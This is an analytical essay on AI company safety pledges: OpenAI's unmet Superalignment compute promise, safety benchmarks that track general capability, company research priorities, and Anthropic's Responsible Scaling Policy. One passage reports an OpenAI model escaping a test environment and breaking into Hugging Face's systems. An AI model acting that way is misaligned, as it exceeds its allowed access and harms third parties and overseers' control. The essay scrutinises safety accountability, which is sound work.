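*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it got far less than 20%. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. Researchers could request extra chips between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

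Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after Sam Altman's brief removal in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. But another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, OpenAI was falling short of its pledge even while its chief scientist was running the team, and the boardroom fight explains only part of the failure.

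Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned days later and was much more critical. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the team and reassigning them.

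That September William Saunders, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, gave the same account to a Senate subcommittee under his own name. He said the leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the commentator Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The article also reports that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

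Most of these sources lost an argument about resources, and people who lose such arguments tend to remember them as unfair. Some of The New Yorker's four sources may also be among Fortune's six. But resentful researchers can still know roughly how big their budget was, and even the source who disagreed with the others about timing agreed that the team never came close to 20%.

### Why nobody could check the 20%

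One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The base was also unclear. "Secured to date" fixes it at July 2023, but OpenAI might have been counting only the chips it was already running, or also those it had contracted to receive later. Either way, a fixed amount becomes a shrinking share of a growing total. Call the July 2023 stock 100 units, and suppose that OpenAI's total compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If the company provides 20 units every year, their share of the total in year $t$ is

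$$\frac{20}{100 \times g^{\,t-1}}$$

In the table, $g$ is 2.5 because Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had grown by a factor of 2.5 each year since 2019. OpenAI's compute may have grown faster or slower.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total compute | Share if it gives 20 units every year | Share if it gives 5 units every year | Share if it gives 1, 1, 1, then 17 units |
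|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 250 | 8% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 625 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1,563 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The most generous schedule delivers 80 units over the four years and each of the others delivers 20, so one reader of the same sentence could expect four times as much as another. By the fourth year, even the most generous schedule takes up little more than 1% of the company's compute.

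Many people understood the promise to be larger than it was. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which leaves out "to date" and makes the amount sound as if it would grow with the company. Leike also left out the qualification when he referred to "20% of compute".

The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2% falls far short of 20 units a year. It probably falls short of 5 units as well, though by less than it seems, because the figure is a share of the company's compute at the time. At the growth rate in the table, OpenAI's total would have more than doubled by May 2024, and 2% of it would have equalled about 4% of the July 2023 stock. However, a back-loaded schedule is compatible with everything Fortune and The New Yorker reported. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has broken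 no promise.

OpenAI was turning down the team's requests for more chips. A slow start would otherwise have been reasonable, since a team of 25 can't immediately make good use of a fifth of a large AI company's chips, and leaving them idle would be wasteful.

### OpenAI's account of the pledge

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman that July to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was upholding the commitment, which "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. NDTV reported that Altman repeated the point on social media the next day. In his answer on the pledge, Kwon gave no figure for the compute spent so far and no schedule for the rest.

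The original announcement supports half of this. In its opening lines, OpenAI introduced the new team and promised the compute "to this effort", which most people took to mean the team. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. A literal reader could therefore accept that some of the 20% would go to other teams.

But in the same announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as additional to the new team's work. Kwon's version covered AI safety in general, so compute spent on stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice could now count towards a promise about superintelligence. Kwon presented this substantial change as what OpenAI had meant all along.

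OpenAI could have defended itself more straightforwardly by saying that it had changed its mind about the best use of the compute. That would have meant admitting that it was changing the pledge, but critics could then have argued with the decision. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this as a turn towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on making future ones safe. Many serious researchers favour that approach, since it is hard to study the failures of a system that doesn't exist yet.

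### What the team produced

The team did real research in the time it had. In December 2023 it published a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. People supervising a superintelligence would be like a weak teacher with a much stronger student, so the team recreated that situation on a small scale by having one existing model teach a stronger one. The paper was about teaching, though Kahn describes the experiments as getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one.

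They first trained a model of about GPT-2's ability to do a task, and had it label new examples, with plenty of mistakes. Then they trained GPT-4 on those flawed labels. If GPT-4 only imitated its teacher, it would learn the mistakes too. If the labels instead prompted it to use what it already knew, it might do better than the teacher. The team measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the student closed:

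$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the teacher's labels scores 75%. The last model has recovered half of the gap between the other two. The team found about that much recovery on ordinary language tasks, and more with a modified training method. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. OpenAI used this kind of preference data to train ChatGPT. The researchers reported this weakness openly, although it concerned the task closest to real alignment work.

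OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside alignment researchers that month, together with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Such grants support research whose results OpenAI doesn't control.

None of this looks like public relations passed off as research, and the paper is evidence against the claim that Superalignment was fake from beginning to end. But good papers don't make up for the missing compute. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, and the July 2023 plan depended on far more compute than these experiments used. Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, had left OpenAI by August 2024.

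### Exit agreements and the price of criticism

Fortune's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. Employees who left had to sign a separation agreement that forbade them to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the ban existed. Anyone who broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The company told staff that people who refused to sign would lose it too.

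After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that it would correct its paperwork and release former employees who asked.

A threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, particularly when the shares at stake make up most of their savings. While the agreements were in force, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence that all was well, because satisfied and frightened people behaved the same way. Open criticism became more credible, since a person who risked a large sum to make it probably believed it. Outsiders also couldn't know how many people were staying silent, because the agreement forbade signers to mention it.

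In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies, including Saunders, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, and to set up a way to anonymously contact the board, regulators and an independent body. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

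OpenAI told the five senators that it would no longer enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. The senators had also asked about tender offers, the occasional events at which employees of a private company can sell their shares. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity, but this didn't answer the question, because a company can hurt its critics without cancelling their shares by barring them from these sales.

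Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, described pressures other than contracts. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that researchers who tried to publish on the risks of advanced AI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial.

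### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on the safety of future, more general AI, and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He also said that some people from Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so disbanding the team did not necessarily end its research.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff since then. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified at trial that the company told her in late 2024 it was dissolving the AGI Readiness team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In September 2024, OpenAI had created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. By early 2026 it had disbanded that team too and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

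Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July 2026, while its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

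These changes are weaker evidence than they look. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, made a case in 2024 for placing Superalignment's researchers in the wider research arm, while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. People who work beside those training the next model may well have more influence than people in a separate group. The departures of 2026 also extended beyond safety staff, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists a former chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer among those who left within about a month. Still, each reorganisation makes a promise harder to track over the years, because the people it was meant to benefit keep moving.

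OpenAI did put substantial resources into safety in August 2026. One of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the hacking ability of a newer model had alarmed the company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training and shifted resources towards safety. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring its riskiest work with a system that adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, and said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

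This cost OpenAI more than the 2023 pledge did, though it would have had to spend some of the money anyway after a break-in at another company. The new 20% is separate from the 20% pledged in 2023. But if that pledge covers safety work of every kind, as Kwon told the senators, OpenAI could count the monitoring towards it and meet its promise on superintelligence without doing any research on the subject. At the growth rate in the table, the system would have to cover only about 6% of OpenAI's compute to use up 20 units in the fourth year.

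### Writing a pledge that outsiders can check

OpenAI could have promised that the Superalignment team would receive at least 5% of its compute in every quarter until July 2027, and that an outside auditor would publish the percentage. That promise would have sounded far less impressive than 20%, but it would have been much more informative, because the public would have known within a few months whether OpenAI was keeping it.

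This version measures the pledge against the computing power the company uses each quarter, so the promised share doesn't shrink as the company grows. The auditor would have to weight chips by their speed, or a company could meet its target with old hardware that nobody else wanted. The quarterly schedule prevents the company from leaving everything to the last year. If a new team can't use 5% straight away, the pledge can start at 1% and rise on stated dates.

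Naming the team that will receive the compute stops a company from relabelling work it would have done anyway. It also makes the promise fragile, because companies have good reasons to reorganise. The pledge could define the work as well as the team, and commit the compute to that work even if the team is dissolved. OpenAI's announcement came close to this when it distinguished superintelligence alignment from the safety of current products.

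The auditor is the hardest part to arrange, because companies treat their total compute as a trade secret. But a percentage wouldn't reveal the total, and accountants routinely examine confidential books. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Auditing how OpenAI divides its compute is a different job, and a planned outside check of how Anthropic divides its own never went ahead.

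## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general ability

Outsiders can easily confuse progress in safety with progress in general ability, because companies demonstrate both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. A company can train a larger model, see its score rise on a test of "truthfulness" or "ethics", and announce that the new model is safer. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, reported in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they tested closely followed models' general ability.

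### One number for general ability

The study covered 26 chat models, trained to converse and follow instructions, and separately 27 base models, trained only to predict text. Anyone could download these models, which came from Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and others. The main analysis left out proprietary models such as GPT-4o, partly for technical reasons.

The researchers first needed a single score for how capable each model was. They took results from 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had an average score of 0 and the same spread. Then they applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many related measurements.

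Imagine each model as a point in a space with 12 dimensions, one per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long cloud. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

$$\text{capabilities score} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{12} z_{12}$$

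Here $z_1$ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and $w_1$ is the weight the analysis gives that benchmark. The score is much like an average of the 12 results, with more weight on the benchmarks that correlate with the rest. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in all the results among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56, for a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen, to 4.85, for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

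For each safety benchmark, the researchers then arranged the scores so that higher meant safer and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This compares two rankings of the same models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places. Two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, so the squares add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

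For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. A safety benchmark whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability is therefore tied to it about as closely as those two maths scores are to each other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

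| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating age, gender and racial groups alike | 0.33 |
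| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to rules when a user tries to get round them | 0.16 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A high correlation suggests that a benchmark mostly measures capabilities. A correlation near zero means it measures something else, which may not be safety, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A negative correlation means that more capable models do worse. The WMDP correlation is negative almost by construction, because the benchmark asks about dangerous subjects and the researchers counted correct answers against the model. It still illustrates that the same progress that makes a model more truthful can make it more helpful to a terrorist.

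The name of a research area is a poor guide to whether its benchmarks measure safety or general ability. Jailbreak tests and an older test called ANLI both come under "adversarial robustness", the ability to cope with inputs designed to cause errors. But ANLI, which consists of sentences that fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure this correlation to decide whether a line of research is about safety, rather than rely on verbal argument.

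The middle of the table is less certain than the ends. With 26 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.33 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.6. These models weren't unrelated, either, since eight of them were versions of Qwen. The figures around 0.8 are much more secure. It also counts in the study's favour that Dan Hendrycks, its senior researcher, had helped create ETHICS, which came out as a capabilities test. (He had also helped create WMDP, which came out well.)

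### A better score from a worse-calibrated model

The study's clearest example is calibration. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, just as it rains on 70% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. For a model's confidence in its chosen answers, the score splits into two parts:

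$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{(\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})}_{\text{refinement}}$$

This is the simple case, in which the model is equally confident about every answer. When its confidence varies, both parts are averages over the different levels of confidence.

In an invented example, a company's old model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The new model is right 85% of the time but always states 95% confidence, so its score is 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1375. The company could truthfully report that its Brier score had fallen by more than 40%, even though the new model is overconfident and all of the improvement comes from answering more questions correctly.

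Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score is still a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, because the model's knowledge stays much the same.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated version, the text contains the answer, so it mostly tests reading. The disambiguated version's correlation with capabilities was 0.77, against −0.37 for the ambiguous version. BBQ's creators had presented the disambiguated version only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues call this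 a mistake and don't allege deceit.

### Safety progress beyond capabilities

Ren and colleagues advise companies to claim a safety improvement only when they have made "differential" progress, meaning safety has improved by more than gains in capabilities would explain. They also want the creators of new safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with capabilities, and to design tests on which a more capable model doesn't automatically do better.

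An outsider could apply the first piece of advice by working out what score to expect from a model of a given ability. Suppose that on some truthfulness test, past models have scored about 50 plus 4 times their capabilities score. A company's old model has a capabilities score of 2 and got the expected 58. Its new model has a capabilities score of 5 and gets 71, so the company announces a gain of 13 points. But the new model's expected score is 70, so 12 of the 13 points came with the extra capability and only one could be due to the company's safety work.

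How much capability raises a safety benchmark score matters as well as how closely the two correlate. If three extra points of capability usually added only half a point to the score, a 13-point gain from a new safety technique would still stand out, even if the correlation were perfect. A commenter called nostalgebraist made this point under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post in which some of the researchers summarised the study. adamk agreed that they could have explained it better.

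Ren and colleagues attribute safety-washing partly to readers' assumption that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be safety research. They also say that companies report flattering metrics when the public or regulators are watching, and that researchers relabel ordinary work in grant applications to suit funders. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. It showed that companies could pass off capabilities as safety on many benchmarks. Apart from the Gemma case, it gave little evidence of how often they do, and none about their motives.

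### Whether the correlations justify the charge

A hospital would rather have a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that companies will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that would otherwise remain. They call this a "bitter lesson", after an essay by Rich Sutton arguing that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake the rest. Their argument is a sound reason not to credit a safety team for the hospital's better chatbot, but it doesn't make the chatbot any less valuable to the hospital.

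The argument assumes that the improvement would have come anyway. A commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, and that their makers had more safety research to draw on. A correlation could therefore arise because companies had worked harder on the safety of their best models. Someone could also manipulate the correlation by choosing which models to include. In reply, adamk said that the correlations don't prove a causal link and that the researchers don't claim the correlations will persist in future models. He saw them as a starting point for asking which problems would remain as models grow.

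The study's appendix supports shash42's argument. On the human-written jailbreaks, the correlation with capabilities was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. More capable base models were much easier to turn to harmful purposes, and the companies' later training, which was real safety work, seems to have removed much of that pattern.

According to adamk and colleagues, training techniques would ideally make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capabilities. If a company found such a technique and its competitors copied it, the relevant benchmarks' correlation with capabilities would rise towards 1, and those benchmarks would look like tools for safety-washing. A high correlation is therefore a reason to ask how a company achieved its score, but it can't show by itself that the company did no safety work.

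Ren and colleagues' argument is weaker for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise models that know more than they do. They count it as prone to safety-washing because accuracy on two of its question sets, GPQA and QuALITY, rises with general capabilities. But GPQA's creators made its science questions extremely hard so that researchers could study whether non-experts can get the truth from a more knowledgeable model. Such experiments measure how well the supervision works. The Superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiments, for instance, largely removed the effect of general ability by comparing differently trained versions of GPT-4.

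Human-feedback training is the hardest case to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes it as a technique that researchers first developed for safety and that also makes models more helpful. The training makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or advise them on committing crimes. It also turns a program that continues text into one that does what the user asked, which is most of what customers pay for.

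A company's use of human-feedback training is therefore weak evidence that it cares about safety, though the research can be sincere and may have prevented a good deal of harm. What a company does when safety and usefulness conflict is better evidence. For example, it might train a model to refuse requests that paying customers want it to fulfil.

### Results on newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to repeating Ren and colleagues' study on newer models. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, mainly on benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It measured capabilities with only two tests of knowledge, so its method was simpler than theirs.

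Across 21 of the models, knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers expanded the sample to about 40 models, the correlations were −0.16 and 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance, but they show how much the answer can depend on the choice of models, as shash42 had warned.

How closely a safety benchmark tracks general ability also depends on how it is scored. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models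 on R-Judge's headline score.

Other recent work found no strong link between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) ranked 18 models and reported cases in which safety fell as reasoning improved.

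These results fit Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between knowing and doing. Scores on tests of whether a model can recognise the right answer tend to rise with general capabilities, but scores on tests of how it behaves often don't. The newer studies mostly test behaviour, where the 2024 correlations were already low or negative, so they don't establish whether TruthfulQA or ETHICS scores still follow capabilities as closely as before.

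The way researchers use two benchmarks also supports the 2024 study. Ren and colleagues had examined LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment and GPQA as a test bed for oversight, and concluded that both mostly measured capabilities. *PropensityBench* used LMArena simply as a measure of capability, and Wang and colleagues used GPQA the same way.

Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in safety depending on who made them. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking results and more than half in the jailbreak results. These shares are rough because each developer contributed only a few models and knowledge tests may miss other abilities. Still, companies can most plausibly take credit or blame for this part of a safety score. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) also found a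 wide spread, from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, though it did not adjust for capability.

Outside testers have found safety improvements that are hard to attribute to general ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards.

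Even a benchmark whose scores don't depend on general ability may measure real harm poorly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They found that 81% tested only for risks their creators had specified in advance, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. They point out that a company could halve its model's score for toxic language without halving the harm the model does.

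### What companies choose to study

A company can also favour its own interests earlier, when it chooses which safety problems to work on. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by subject and considered how each subject might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

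| Research area | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer embarrassing answers |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Attracts skilled researchers; commercial benefits are indirect |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use models for higher-stakes work |
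| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and for claims that a model is safe |
| Model organisms (small models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | Little gain; may alarm the public or create legal liability |
| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 | Hard to blame one company when something goes wrong |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little publicity value outside expert circles |

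The remaining ten papers covered honesty, power-seeking, safety by design and the removal of dangerous knowledge. The largest category has the most obvious commercial value, as critics would predict. Interpretability fits that prediction less well, since most customers never see it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

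Anthropic researchers also pioneered work on model organisms. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected this work to do little for a company's reputation and possibly harm it. If they were right, such a paper is better evidence that a company is serious about safety than another paper on human feedback, because the company has less to gain from publishing it.

In a larger survey, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for research on what happens once the public is using a model. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Using a language model to help, they classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses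 and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these subjects, or about 67 papers after dividing credit for joint work. Nine were about medicine and eight about misinformation, compared with 53 on each from the universities. None of the papers on how AI affects people's behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.ai over such harms. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern about human extinction that draws attention to the model and away from the product people use.

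Companies contributed much more to research on accuracy, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. They wrote 24 of the 52 papers on it (46%), compared with 30% of all papers in the survey. Inaccurate answers put customers off, so this again fits the commercial explanation.

However, only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with the high-risk subjects, even though universities don't sell chatbots. Part of the shortage may be because outside researchers rarely have access to records of how people use the products. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general (16%, against the universities' 12%), which is evidence against the claim that they neglect safety research altogether.

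The list of high-risk subjects also reflects a view about which dangers matter. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might not worry about a shortage of papers on advertising.

### What counts of papers leave out

Both surveys have gaps that could change their results. Strauss and colleagues' data omits the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's main paper on human-feedback training. They counted fewer than 18,000 citations for all of OpenAI's other work. They also left out system cards, where a company might describe the safeguards on a finished product. Delaney and colleagues corrected an early version of their survey because faulty code had excluded relevant papers. They counted no papers on interacting AI systems, but they acknowledge that this reflects their search rules, since DeepMind had published related work that didn't meet them.

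Companies also have good reasons to keep some safety research private. A paper explaining how a model detects attacks could help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues think robustness may receive more attention than their count suggests. A company might also withhold a finding because it would help competitors or embarrass the company, and an outsider can't tell which.

A count of papers also gives a week's work the same weight as a two-year project, and it doesn't show whether anyone used the results in a product. Delaney and colleagues cite the Superalignment team's experiment with weak and strong models as an example of research on human feedback. A survey of this kind would count that experiment as one paper and leave out the computing power that OpenAI refused the team.

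## A promise to pause: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework. It promised to match its safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities, and to stop training or releasing stronger models if the safeguards fell behind. It built many of those safeguards, but withdrew the promise to stop in February 2026. Anthropic published each version of its policy with a list of changes, so anyone can see what it promised and when that changed. OpenAI, by contrast, gave outsiders almost no way to check its pledge of computing power.

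### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) limited its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks, in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation. For example, terrorists might use a model to make a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own against its designers' intentions. In the original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic credited the idea for the policy to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR.

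The policy was a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic named dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and tested its new models for them. If a model reached one of these capability thresholds, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 called for stronger barriers to misuse and better security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without those barriers. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause until they were. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later.

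A model could cross a threshold between two rounds of tests, so Anthropic required tests every three months and a safety margin that allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, it listed its lapses on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers. Tests without these techniques can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and responded partly by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed six months between assessments and dropped the fixed margin.

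### An exception in a footnote

Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start, which the company later widened. Williams and Freund quote both versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. A single careless competitor could now trigger the exception, which is a realistic possibility in a fast-moving industry.

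Anthropic made the promise sound much firmer than this. On its opening page, version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes an earlier statement that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling got too far ahead of safety measures.

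Employees reportedly went further in private. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a LessWrong post. A commenter there recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic staff had said that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. The commenter had been asking about a different supposed promise, that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art. Staff disputed that promise and pointed to the scaling policy as the explicit one. This is one person's recollection of private conversations, but it fits the published wording, and Karnofsky conceded that people had easily formed this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

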